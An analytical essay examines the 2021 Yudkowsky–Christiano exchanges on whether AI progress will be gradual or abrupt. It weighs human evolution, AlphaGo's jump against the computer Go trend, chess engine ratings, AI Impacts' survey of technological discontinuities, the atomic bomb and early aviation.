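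Christiano replied that a new method usually starts out worse than the one it will replace. If the stakes are high, he argued, people notice and invest in the new method well before it catches up, so you can compare the two methods' progress and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. In the same thread, he put a 10 to 20 percent probability on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagined.

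This answer works well when the old and new methods do the same job at different levels of quality, but less well for something that doesn't work at all until the last piece is in place. Another commenter pointed out that a researcher may have sound reasons for believing in her approach that she can't easily explain to investors, in which case heavy competition alone won't eliminate secrets.

Yudkowsky thought even financial markets showed less foresight than Christiano's argument required of AI investors. On 20 September 2021, prices were falling sharply amid financial trouble at Evergrande, a Chinese company Yudkowsky had been reading about for several weeks. He asked why traders hadn't reacted earlier if foresight smooths things out, and he asked the same about Covid and the mortgage crisis. Traders can act on what they know far more easily than anybody can enter the semiconductor industry,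 and people can't trade the economic impact of AI directly.

Christiano replied that the market had opened on Tuesday 1.5 percent below Friday's close, after drifting down 2.5 percent over the previous two weeks, and he left readers to draw their own conclusions. Yudkowsky said that 2 percent was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande itself. The example is fair evidence that investors can react late, but weaker evidence that production will jump, because share prices can change as soon as traders change their minds, while factories take time to build.

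### Humans and chimpanzees

Human evolution was Yudkowsky's most important example. He said chimps have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the effect on their surroundings. Natural selection didn't add very many genes to produce the human brain. It selected for skills like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, but the resulting brain could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change to a design can sometimes make it work across a huge range of new problems, and that AI researchers could come across such a change too.

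Yudkowsky suggested that chimps already have perception, a library of concepts, and memory for both events and skills, and that adding some reflection might produce a human. Once an AI had a working brain of this kind, he argued, people could make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors.

Christiano had replied that evolution, unlike AI developers, wasn't selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, agreeing that people who aim for generality should get a somewhat different curve. GPT-3 and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play many games, already had a wide but shallow generality that no animal has. But he thought Christiano was going from "this time is different" to "this time will be smooth" without an argument, and he said that expecting that particular curve was asking for a specific miracle.

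Christiano also argued that because generality is so valuable, designers will give up other things to get it early, so the first general AIs will be weaker than humans. Yudkowsky thought this was very plausible but didn't see how it helped Christiano's case. He thought somebody would put 100 times as much computing power into such an exciting result, and the argument didn't show that the next stage would take five years. He added that the weak AI might also be able to write code and do exact arithmetic, which early humans couldn't.

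Yudkowsky seems right that humans are evidence that such designs exist, but they are much less informative about whether an industry looking for generality would find weaker versions years earlier.

### Was it mostly brain size?

On 21 September, Cotra asked how much of Yudkowsky's view depended on the step from chimps to humans being about something other than brain size. He said the world would be pretty different, and intelligence less frightening, if evolution had just added more of the same and got predictable gains.

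Yudkowsky didn't think larger brains alone could explain human intelligence, because other animals should then have developed it first. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human brains, and a large dinosaur would have spent a smaller share of its energy on extra brain than a hominid (a member of the human line) did. Since dinosaurs' brains didn't grow dramatically, he inferred that hominids must have had better algorithms, which gave them more intelligence for each added synapse (a connection between nerve cells).

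Cotra pointed out that elephants have fewer synapses than humans. She also thought the evolutionary pressure towards intelligence might have been only weak or moderate, in which case a few million years of brain growth could fully explain human intelligence. She asked Yudkowsky how long he thought it should have taken, and whether he had a calculation.

Yudkowsky had no quantitative analysis ready to cite. She had looked in his earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and elsewhere, and found only qualitative statements. He said you could do one by assuming that fitness rises smoothly with intelligence, that intelligence rises smoothly with brain size, and that energy use is proportional to brain activity. You would then fit the curves to hominids and show that large dinosaurs should have evolved the same way sooner. The gap matters because a dinosaur might need little extra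 energy for a larger brain and still be better off without one, if being cleverer hardly helped it survive.

Christiano guessed that chimps and humans differed mainly in brain size, or the number of neurons. He said brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds, which he didn't see in other animals. Birds are smart, and their small brains use little energy. Primates evidently could have had more efficient brains too, but they didn't evolve them. So you can't argue that dinosaurs would have evolved intelligence just because their bodies could have supported it.

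Yudkowsky instead took the birds as evidence that algorithms matter more than brain size. If intelligence were about size, he said, brains should have grown fastest in the largest or best-fed animals, but they grew fastest in animals that were already clever. Christiano replied that the same pattern would appear if chimps and birds already had good algorithms and were now scaling them up. He estimated that elephants would have become highly intelligent within perhaps 100 million years, and dinosaurs within hundreds of millions. In his view, primates beat the birds to it only "by a hair".

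Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had been arguing for better algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not for a major innovation between chimps and humans. He agreed that his model didn't require the later innovation in the same way. He said natural selection is smooth enough that the last common ancestor of chimps and humans should already have had 95 percent of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked. He still expected to find many genetic changes to brain circuitry from the period when hominid brains were expanding, but he was less sure of this.

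This concession weakens the simplest version of the chimp argument, in which a single late trick gave humans general intelligence. The argument still counts against the idea that impact grows in step with technology. Even if Christiano is right that extra brain size explains most of the difference between humans and chimps, a moderate increase in size came with an immense increase in what the species could do.

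Brain size has some relationship with intelligence among humans. Christiano extended that relationship down to a chimp's brain, allowed for modest adaptations to culture, and got a rough difference of about four standard deviations. At the usual 15 points each, that puts a chimp level with a human with an IQ of 40. He had expected chimps to be far stupider than the extrapolation predicted, and when they weren't, he took the size explanation more seriously.

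Yudkowsky thought this was blatantly false and asked whether there was a smooth graph behind it. He said that most people with an IQ of 40 probably have damaged brains rather than scaled-down ones, and that enough damage produces a coma patient who can't compete with any primate. Christiano granted that this made the comparison difficult. He was relying on the size of the extrapolated gap, which was already as large as the effect of a completely debilitating developmental problem. He supplied no graph, and an extrapolation that far outside the normal human range is weak evidence.

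By the end, the two were closer than they sounded. Christiano was willing to count the algorithmic changes that usually come with size as part of what he meant by "size". He could accept that the difference between humans and ancestors with brains a third as large was something like the step from LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) to transformers (the kind behind GPT-3). In return, he wanted Yudkowsky to accept about ten such steps further back. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent steps and 243 earlier ones. Christiano first said "sure", then that 27 wasn't plausible, and Yudkowsky said he was confused again about where they disagreed.

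Yudkowsky suggested a test whose result people could see before any takeoff. If systems like GPT stopped improving with more layers and needed a new architecture to get much further, he would count that as evidence that humans differ qualitatively from their common ancestor with chimps.

They also disagreed about what a forecaster could have foreseen 20,000 years ago. Yudkowsky thought someone reasoning like Christiano would barely have noticed humans then, because their handaxes were nothing compared with what evolution had already built, such as livers and wasp stings. Christiano thought the acceleration was already plain. Brains had been growing quickly for millions of years and culture had been speeding up for hundreds of thousands, so someone extrapolating those trends would have expected enormous changes within tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky doubted that he could have predicted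 this without having seen the future or other planets.

### Cheetahs and the pile of G

On 4 November, Yudkowsky tried to explain why general intelligence might attract so little investment until late. Brains produce what he called G, which can make other things, but it takes a lot of G before those things beat the competition. As late as 1,000 years ago, humans still couldn't go faster than cheetahs. A sensible investor running the cheetahs' evolution, and free to copy other species, would have put money into muscles and tendons and envied falcons. By the time humans were worth copying, the competition was almost over.

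In Yudkowsky's analogy, the AI counterparts of cheetahs are things like factory robots. Companies could invest heavily in them while the line of research leading to AGI stayed small, because its systems didn't yet have enough general intelligence to make a good robot.

Christiano accepted the analogy up to that point. But he cared about when AI could replace the people who *design* robots, which may happen long before it is the best robot. Evolution has no counterpart to this, since cheetahs evolved without human breeders to improve them. He expected the AGI line to be mediocre before it was great, and the mediocre version to be extremely valuable for speeding up research, mostly on AGI itself. Yudkowsky said that if AI was replacing humans at designing better robots, it sounded to him as if the world was about to end or already had. This returned them to the question of how long the mediocre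 stage would last.

Yudkowsky also observed that humans had won their race with no competitors. Christiano described the competitors as tens of millions of years behind, and granted that this looked more like Yudkowsky's model than his own. But he didn't think they could infer much about companies from it, because companies, unlike species, can raise huge sums and join forces, and he expected large coalitions to beat small ones.

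One commenter objected that people *had* invested in better cheetahs, by breeding horses for thousands of years at enormous expense, and that cars and planes then surpassed the horses. Christiano agreed that a faster-improving method often overtakes an established one, but didn't see how that hurt his case.

Christiano and Yudkowsky even disagreed about whether human brains had been of little use early on. Christiano thought they were already excellent at running a body. He expected that a human brain in an elephant's body, given time to practise, would beat a real elephant without using tools. Yudkowsky found this view strange and wondered whether it was the root of their disagreement. Christiano had no expert evidence and said he could change his mind if humans turned out not to be that good at controlling their movements. He said this would make AGI seem less like other machine learning,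 but wouldn't by itself persuade him of a fast takeoff.

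## Did AlphaGo break the trend in computer Go?

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, was the recent case Yudkowsky relied on most. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Until then, a top professional could give the best programs a three-stone head start and still win, according to a University of Alberta timeline. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee Sedol of South Korea 4–1 in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, then the world number one, 3–0 in May 2017.

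Since 2006, earlier Go programs had relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing many random games from it. They lacked a player's intuitive sense of who is ahead, and Quanta Magazine described AlphaGo's advance as a way of capturing something very similar. DeepMind trained one neural network to predict good human players' moves, using 150,000 of their games. A second network estimated who was winning, and the tree search used both.

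When the Fan Hui result came out in January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that it was a sign that little time remained before powerful AI, unlike Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov or robotic cars. He put AlphaGo at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go, an observation he credited to DeepMind's own paper. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, he put more emphasis on the speed of progress. In two years, Go had gone from no program coming close to beating a professional to programs so superhuman that DeepMind was hardly bothering any more. He concluded that something that looks like foom doesn't even require self-improvement.

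Yudkowsky hadn't predicted any of this, and he lost money betting against it. Superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts) gave AlphaGo a 20 percent chance against Lee, and Yudkowsky didn't disagree. As the match approached, he got nervous and suggested that a friend buy out of a bet on it, but only because he no longer trusted the superforecasters to know more than he did. Lee had said after the Fan Hui match that he could beat AlphaGo. Events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five, so AlphaGo's win is weak evidence against the forecasters. Whether their forecast was wrong is also a separate question from whether Go programs had left their trend.

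### Christiano's measurement

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and on 21 September 2021 he tried to measure it. He started with Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a MIRI report, which he read as showing that Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. A stone is a unit of handicap. The weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game, and each makes up for roughly one amateur rank.

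By 2012 the best programs had reached about 4 or 5 dan, a strong amateur level. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was 4 or 5 stones stronger, according to DeepMind's figures, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to greater computing power during play. This gain roughly matches the earlier rate of improvement. Christiano also thought this version was within one or two stones of the best humans, so overtaking them didn't require a large further improvement.

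But it was a prototype and still improving quickly, so he looked at the strongest version DeepMind had by the end, which was about 8 stones better. He now estimated that DeepMind was 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend, with about 3 due to computing power. He suggested 6 years ahead of schedule, then settled on about 5, because he suspected that DeepMind's way of calculating ratings overstated the margin.

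Christiano calls this version AlphaZero, but the *Nature* paper he links to is about AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017. AlphaGo Zero played only Go, had a single network, learned without any human games, and was superhuman after three days of playing against itself. AlphaZero came later and also played chess. Christiano uses the initials "AGZ" later the same day, so "AlphaZero" was probably a slip, and the figures are for AlphaGo Zero. The period is therefore five years, from 2012 to 2017.

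About two and a half hours later he redid the sum in Elo points. Elo is a rating scale for game players on which the difference between two ratings gives the expected score. A player who is D points ahead should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

per game, counting a win as 1. DeepMind treated one stone as 230 points, which corresponds to scoring about 79 percent. Christiano thought the old rate of progress was more like 200 points a year, and DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo Zero some 3,200 points above the 2012 programs:

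3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress, and 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead.

From 11 years, he subtracted at least two for hardware, plus something for the tendency of self-play to inflate differences at the top of the scale, and got 7 to 9. He then edited the message to say that his overall best guess was probably 10, and agreed that this was much bigger than 5. He didn't explain the change to 10, though subtracting at least 2 from 11 leaves at most 9.

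Much of the doubling in his estimate came from the pace he assumed for earlier Go programs. If they gained a full stone a year, 3,200 points works out to 9 years ahead, and if they gained 200 points a year, it works out to 11. He also deducted less for hardware the second time. His estimate of AlphaGo Zero's strength rose only slightly, from the 12 or 13 stones he had started the morning with to about 14 (3,200 points at 230 points to the stone). So "about ten years" depends a good deal on how fast Go programs were improving before anyone kept careful records.

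### How good is the yardstick?

Yudkowsky went for the stones first. He asked what the chess graph would look like if you measured it in pawn handicaps, and worried that somebody had gone through the past until they found a metric that made AlphaGo look predictable. The obvious metric was Elo. Christiano replied that he had been using "stone" to mean a fixed difference in Elo all along, and Yudkowsky accepted that. Christiano added that the Go graph wasn't made with hindsight, since it dated from 2014. (Grace's report is from 2013, which only helps him.)

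That seems to answer the charge of hindsight, but it creates a smaller problem. Christiano said Go programs improved by a stone a year until 2015, and a report from 2013 can't cover the last two years of that period.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the earlier programs had really been 5-dan amateurs. Going from there to a 9-dan professional in four years seemed to him a very large leap, and he wondered whether the programs had earned their ranks under narrow conditions such as timed matches. The records are poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cites a warning by David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, that ratings from before programs played on the online server KGS are unreliable because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists hardware among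 the weaknesses of its data: programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors eleven months later. However, a Go player in a later comment thread recalled people using Zen, a program that reached 5 dan in 2011, as a training opponent. The player thought that by 2014 it was useful even to people preparing for professional certification.

Ratings at the top of the scale are even less reliable. A gap of 3,200 points means that the 2012 program should win about one game in 100 million against the stronger program, which nobody can check by playing. DeepMind had to link the two through programs of intermediate strength, and errors in those links add up. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had wondered whether Elo still measured quite the same thing far above human level, among a handful of the newest programs. Christiano agreed that it was extremely problematic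 there. Researchers have since found adversarial strategies that beat superhuman Go programs, which makes the worry more concrete.

Two head-to-head results measure the gains without a long chain of comparisons. In DeepMind's 2016 paper, AlphaGo won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs, which by the Elo formula is a lead of about 1,080 points, or 4.7 stones. In October 2017, AI Impacts records, the self-taught version won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie in May. That is a gain of about 360 points in five months, which would have taken nearly two years at the old rate.

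The first of these figures complicates Christiano's claim that the original AlphaGo was roughly on trend, which rested on a comparison with the programs of 2012. AlphaGo was about five years ahead of the other programs DeepMind tested it against, assuming progress of 200 points a year. Both can be true if those programs had hardly improved since 2012, and progress in the best rank on KGS had in fact slowed. In that case, AlphaGo returned computer Go to a trend it had been falling below, and anyone following the field saw an improvement of four or five stones at once.

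This may be why the two men were surprised by different things. Yudkowsky said that most of his shock came from the win over Fan and little from the win over Lee, and that AlphaGo Zero was a milder surprise because by then there was a precedent. (He remembered Fan as a high-dan professional, but Fan was a 2-dan, on a scale that goes up to 9.) On Christiano's measure, though, the version that beat Fan was about on the long-run trend line, and nearly all of the ten years came afterwards.

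### Did anyone see it coming?

Yudkowsky suspected hindsight here too. He didn't recall AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to challenge the 8-dan professionals and would challenge for the world championship a year later.

Nobody seems to have announced quite that, but there were public signs. The blog post *Deep learning for… Go* (December 2014) discusses a neural network by Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey that beat some existing Go programs while looking only one move ahead. The post also raises the question of what would happen if someone combined the network with a deep search. Eight days later, Aja Huang told a mailing list of Go programmers about a paper he and his colleagues had just submitted, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Huang, 2014). Readers of that list therefore had the main idea about ten months before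 AlphaGo played Fan. In January 2016, Huang announced AlphaGo's win over Fan and a match in March to see whether there was finally a program stronger than any human.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Yamashita's forecast is the better evidence for Christiano because it used the method he recommends. But the trend slowed after 2011, and repeating the extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date, which makes the forecast a bit less impressive.

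Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was on record at the time as saying AlphaGo would win because it was predictably on trend. Such a prediction would have impressed Yudkowsky and made AI look more regular than it had in his experience. Christiano said he could search his old comments for mentions of Go, but the conversation moved on to Moravec without his reporting any. A week earlier, Christiano had guessed that progress in Go would look fine if you plotted Elo against time or research spending, but added that he didn't know the details and shouldn't get much credit for saying so after the event.

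### The same method in chess

Christiano had brought up chess to find out what Yudkowsky thought a trend break should look like. Yudkowsky guessed that the graph for chess engines jumped a bit with Deep Blue, levelled off, and then jumped again with DeepMind's programs. He didn't hold this view strongly, and he didn't remember anyone saying that the chess trend was breaking upwards.

The graph is smoother than he guessed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the Swedish rating list that Christiano also linked to, and finds no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress. The largest notable jump was four years, in 2008, though AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts it in 2007 and at a bit over five years. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from human beginner to superhuman, according to AI Impacts' *Time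 for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

DeepMind's self-taught approach made much less difference to chess than to Go. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) puts the leading conventional program, Stockfish, at about 3,400 Elo and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. It also puts the rise in the best rating at about 50 points a year, so AlphaZero's gain equaled about two years of progress. Programmers had been competing hard over chess engines for decades, while Zen, one of the best Go programs, was mostly one person's work. The contrast is what you'd expect if neglected fields see larger jumps.

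The comparison with chess isn't clean, though, because chess may have had little room left for a jump. The same Princeton essay cites an estimate that perfect play would rate around 3,600. If so, AlphaZero would already score 36 percent against a perfect opponent, and even a flawless program would have been only four years ahead of Stockfish. And as Yudkowsky said, DeepMind was aiming for simpler code that could do more things, rather than for raw strength in chess.

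The comparison with chess also supports Yudkowsky in one respect. He thought programs had climbed from good human play to the very top much faster in Go than in chess. Christiano answered that going from strong amateur to best human took decades in both games, but this is hard to reconcile with his own figures, which put Go programs at 4 or 5 dan in 2012 and AlphaGo's win over Lee in 2016. *Where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, a blog post on Grace's data, describes gradual improvement in Go programs and then a pretty big leap, which fits those figures better.

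### What a ten-year jump is evidence for

The ten-year jump is larger than any AI Impacts found in chess, and Christiano was right to change his position. But it is the total for several versions of AlphaGo over about two years, and AI Impacts defines a discontinuity by the effect of a single advance on the trend. By that definition, each version would have its own, smaller jump.

Christiano could accept all this without changing his view of AI, since he didn't expect powerful AI to come from a field as neglected as Go had been. He wasn't surprised that DeepMind won with a prototype, given how much more engineering had gone into it than into any earlier Go program. He conceded that if AI's work on improving AI went the way AlphaZero had, the improvement would happen extremely fast.

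Yudkowsky answered that you could have said the same reassuring things about software. Companies were already spending billions on better software in 2015, he said, but this made no difference to Go because no other team of 15 people with Google's chips was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. Christiano replied that spending on software in general was never a reason to expect slow progress in Go, where spending was tiny. He seems right about Go, but applying his reply to AI raises the earlier problem of how broadly to define a field before calling it crowded.

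AlphaGo also supports Yudkowsky's view less than his use of it suggests. He admitted that he couldn't have said in 2015 that Go would be the field to break upwards from its trend, and that he would have needed a portfolio of trends to bet against an imaginary Christiano of that year. One break in such a portfolio is weak evidence until you know how many of the other trends held. The trend in chess did hold, and Christiano's view allowed for a break in Go anyway.

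## Which past technologies are the right comparison?

Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought that the history of technology supported his view. On 21 September 2021, in the log of Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said he expected AI to resemble semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets or almost any other technology, while Yudkowsky expected it to resemble nuclear weapons. Christiano considered nuclear weapons the extreme of what was plausible, a case in which somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage. He added that Yudkowsky probably thought the opposite, that past technologies in general suggested a hard takeoff and only a peculiar selection of them suggested a soft one.

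Yudkowsky called steady progress "narrowly precedented", meaning that it occurs in competitive industries where many small improvements add up. In his discussion with Christiano, he asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. Amazon is a doubtful example, though, because when most customers choose whichever company is slightly better, small differences in the product lead to huge differences in company size, even if the technology has improved steadily.

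### Innovation or industry?

Yudkowsky suggested that the question was whether AGI is more like an innovation or more like a performance figure for an entire industry, and Christiano agreed that this captured the difference between them.

Christiano saw innovation and industry as stages of one technology. Innovations start small and become industries as they grow, so they rarely have a big impact while they are still innovations. He thought deep learning was already a stereotypical industry in 2021. Early prototypes such as AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had changed people's views very fast. More recent ideas increasingly had the same effect as a modest increase in model size, so a laboratory without the idea could largely make up for it by spending more. He thought the roadmap for deep learning was nearly as clear as the one for semiconductors.

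Yudkowsky hadn't imagined that there was a roadmap to AGI; he was thinking of somebody building a thing that fooms and bypasses the economy. He also said he expected AGI to be different from earlier technologies, and that if it were just like coal, nuclear weapons or viral biology, he wouldn't worry about it more than he worried about those. His use of history is therefore largely defensive. Past jumps can show that a jump is possible, but he needs other reasons to expect one from AI.

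### A survey of jumps

The research group AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, and both men could have used its results in 2021. The group published them in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The researchers collected technologies that people thought had advanced abruptly, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and chose measures with historical data they could find. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate and subtracted the time that had actually passed. In AI Impacts' example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least a hundred "large". They also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the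 earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to lie well outside it.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Of these, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress and 15 contained a large one. Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust, and the paper describes each of them.

| Event | Date | What jumped |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | height of the tallest structure |
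| SS *Great Eastern* | 1850s | size of the largest ship |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | the same |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | altitude of a man-made object |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | longest bridge span |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight |
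| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | warmest temperature of superconduction |

Several of these technologies were not much use at first. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month. It took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

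Data from AI Impacts are consistent with Christiano's claim that jumps happen in quantities people aren't directly trying to improve. AI Impacts sorted its measures by how closely they tracked the technology's purpose. Eleven of the 16 trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, contained a large jump. None of the six trends in product performance did, but six is a small number, and the researchers used their own judgment to decide which measures counted as performance.

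Other results fit Yudkowsky's view better. On average, large robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of the total progress in a trend, and Grace came to think that jumps were more common than she had supposed. Fifteen of the trends also had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Someone extrapolating the old trend would have missed the jump, and their forecasts would then have been further off each year.

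The survey is a poor source for a base rate, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large robust jump, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so they treat the figure as a loose upper bound. The same data give an average of about 0.1 percent per trend per year. Over 30 years that adds up to a chance of about 3 percent, a tenth of the other figure. (The yearly rate has its own problem, since some of the trends run through thousands of years with hardly any data.)

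The assumed shape of the trend also matters. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the growth of naval ships had been closer to hyperbolic, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. Christiano expected AI to grow hyperbolically, so whether a future advance in AI counts as a jump could also depend on which curve is used.

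### The atomic bomb

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano wanted to dismiss the atomic bomb too. He said it arguably hadn't changed the outcome of the Second World War, since Japan surrendered to a bluff about how many bombs the United States had. He was sure somebody could draw a graph on which nuclear weapons looked like business as usual, especially if it showed industry-wide destruction per dollar rather than destruction per bomb.

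AI Impacts had already gathered the figures for both graphs. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The atomic bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

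There was no such jump in cost-effectiveness, because the first atomic bombs cost more per unit of energy than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate with the same energy cost about $5,600. Making one more atomic bomb in 1946 cost about $335 million, or about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent for a 20,000-ton yield. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by then raises the figure to about $111,000 a ton.

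The comparison is rough because the figures for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of the bomb, which makes conventional weapons look too cheap. But energy overstates how much a large bomb destroys. The area a blast flattens grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a 20,000-ton bomb flattens about 740 times as much as a one-ton bomb, not 20,000 times. Destruction per aircraft sent does show a jump, because one plane could now destroy as much as hundreds could before.

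Christiano accepted that the atomic bomb was a more abrupt development than almost any other technology, but he thought it was much less abrupt than what Yudkowsky expected from AI. The bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop. He said that a few more years and tens of billions more would have made it a significant improvement in destruction or deterrence per dollar, though not an insane one. Later figures are roughly consistent with this. An American plan from 2013 implies a price of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, a twenty-sixth of the price of TNT in 1920, although some of those weapons may be refurbished old ones.

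His argument about the scale of the effort was weaker. He said it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country outspending practically the rest of the world on weapons, and that it took a large share of that country's military resources. He then corrected himself, putting the United States at about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions and the Manhattan Project at only a couple of percent of the total. So a project with about a fiftieth of the money produced the biggest break in the field. If the world spent $1 trillion a year on AI research, a similar share would be $20 billion. That would be a huge project, but it could easily be quite different from what most of the money was funding.

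The main reason for the jump seems to be that physicists discovered so late that nuclear weapons were possible. A few years before the first bombs, not even physicists generally thought they were, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, so nobody had considered a smaller investment and turned it down. The United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised it could. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that the bombs were already worth building by the time of the discovery. This is compatible with Christiano's belief that people invest once they see the value, but his forecast could fail in the same way if somebody discovers the key to AGI when the money and computers to exploit it are already there.

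Readers still argue over how much of this suddenness came from physics. In the discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant says that scaling up production of uranium and plutonium was part of the progress, so the chain reaction doesn't fully explain the suddenness. Another objects to choosing the measure and the time window to fit a story.

### The Wright Flyer

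Yudkowsky thought the Wright Flyer, the first powered aeroplane, was as good an example as the bomb. He said the Wright brothers had built earlier prototypes, but none that flew 80 percent slower. Christiano replied that the Flyer had to become much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as it improved. He said this was closely related to why so few people had been working on it.

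Aviation jumped in 1903 if the measure is whether a machine can fly, but its progress in speed looks gradual. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one jump between 1903 and 1976 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, a 19-year jump by the British jet Fairey Delta 2 in 1956.

Crossing the Atlantic is a different case again, because planes got faster for years before they had the range to do it. Grace reports that the Flyer's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. An aeroplane that crossed the ocean at that speed in 1903 would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner. AI Impacts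 counts this as a jump of 351 years in the speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic.

So steady progress in speed and range produced a jump in how fast passengers and weapons could cross the Atlantic. That is close to Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds between technology and impact. But anyone who had plotted the speed and range of planes could have seen the jump coming, and Grace says the same about the intercontinental missile. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so once rockets had the range, a huge jump in speed was certain. Christiano's method works in such cases if the forecaster follows the new technology's own trend and knows the threshold, such as the 1,600 miles a plane had to fly to cross the Atlantic. Nobody in the exchanges knew the equivalent threshold for AI.

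### How much weight should a base rate get?

MIRI published *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* in December 2021. According to MIRI's index, the conversation took place between 23 September and 2 October. In much of it, Rob Bensinger, who edited the series, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argue about whether a list of past technologies is relevant.

Christiano expected prototypes to matter little because making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and more people do that work when the returns are bigger. Yudkowsky agreed that it often takes a lot of work. But in Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he said the conclusion also requires that the work costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will spend $10 billion first, and that $10 billion already buys a large part of the benefit. He thought some work takes 20 or 200 people, and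 that a core group of researchers often doesn't scale well past 50.

Bensinger's objection was more basic. He had already said in *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky* that whether an algorithm that needs little compute can reason about science as well as a person is a fact about the physical world. In the later conversation, he argued that physics doesn't depend on what humans consider impactful. The first AGI will have whatever impact general intelligence gives it, and we can learn almost nothing about that from the first steam engine or the first telescope. He compared using a base rate for all technologies to worrying, while in a bookshop, that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. He thought humans were the relevant case, because general intelligence has already taken over the world once.

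Shah answered that if new discoveries in many fields rarely have an immediate impact, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is. Without further information, he would expect that reason to apply to AI too. He suggested starting from about a 5 percent chance of an abrupt impact, as if one in 20 past technologies had had one, and then adjusting for what is special about AI. He would have adjusted a lot for nuclear weapons, because they used entirely new physics. He saw nothing comparable in AI unless general intelligence is different in kind from what neural networks do. He thought Yudkowsky believed that it is, but he was not convinced himself, and he thought something like this was a crux of the disagreement.

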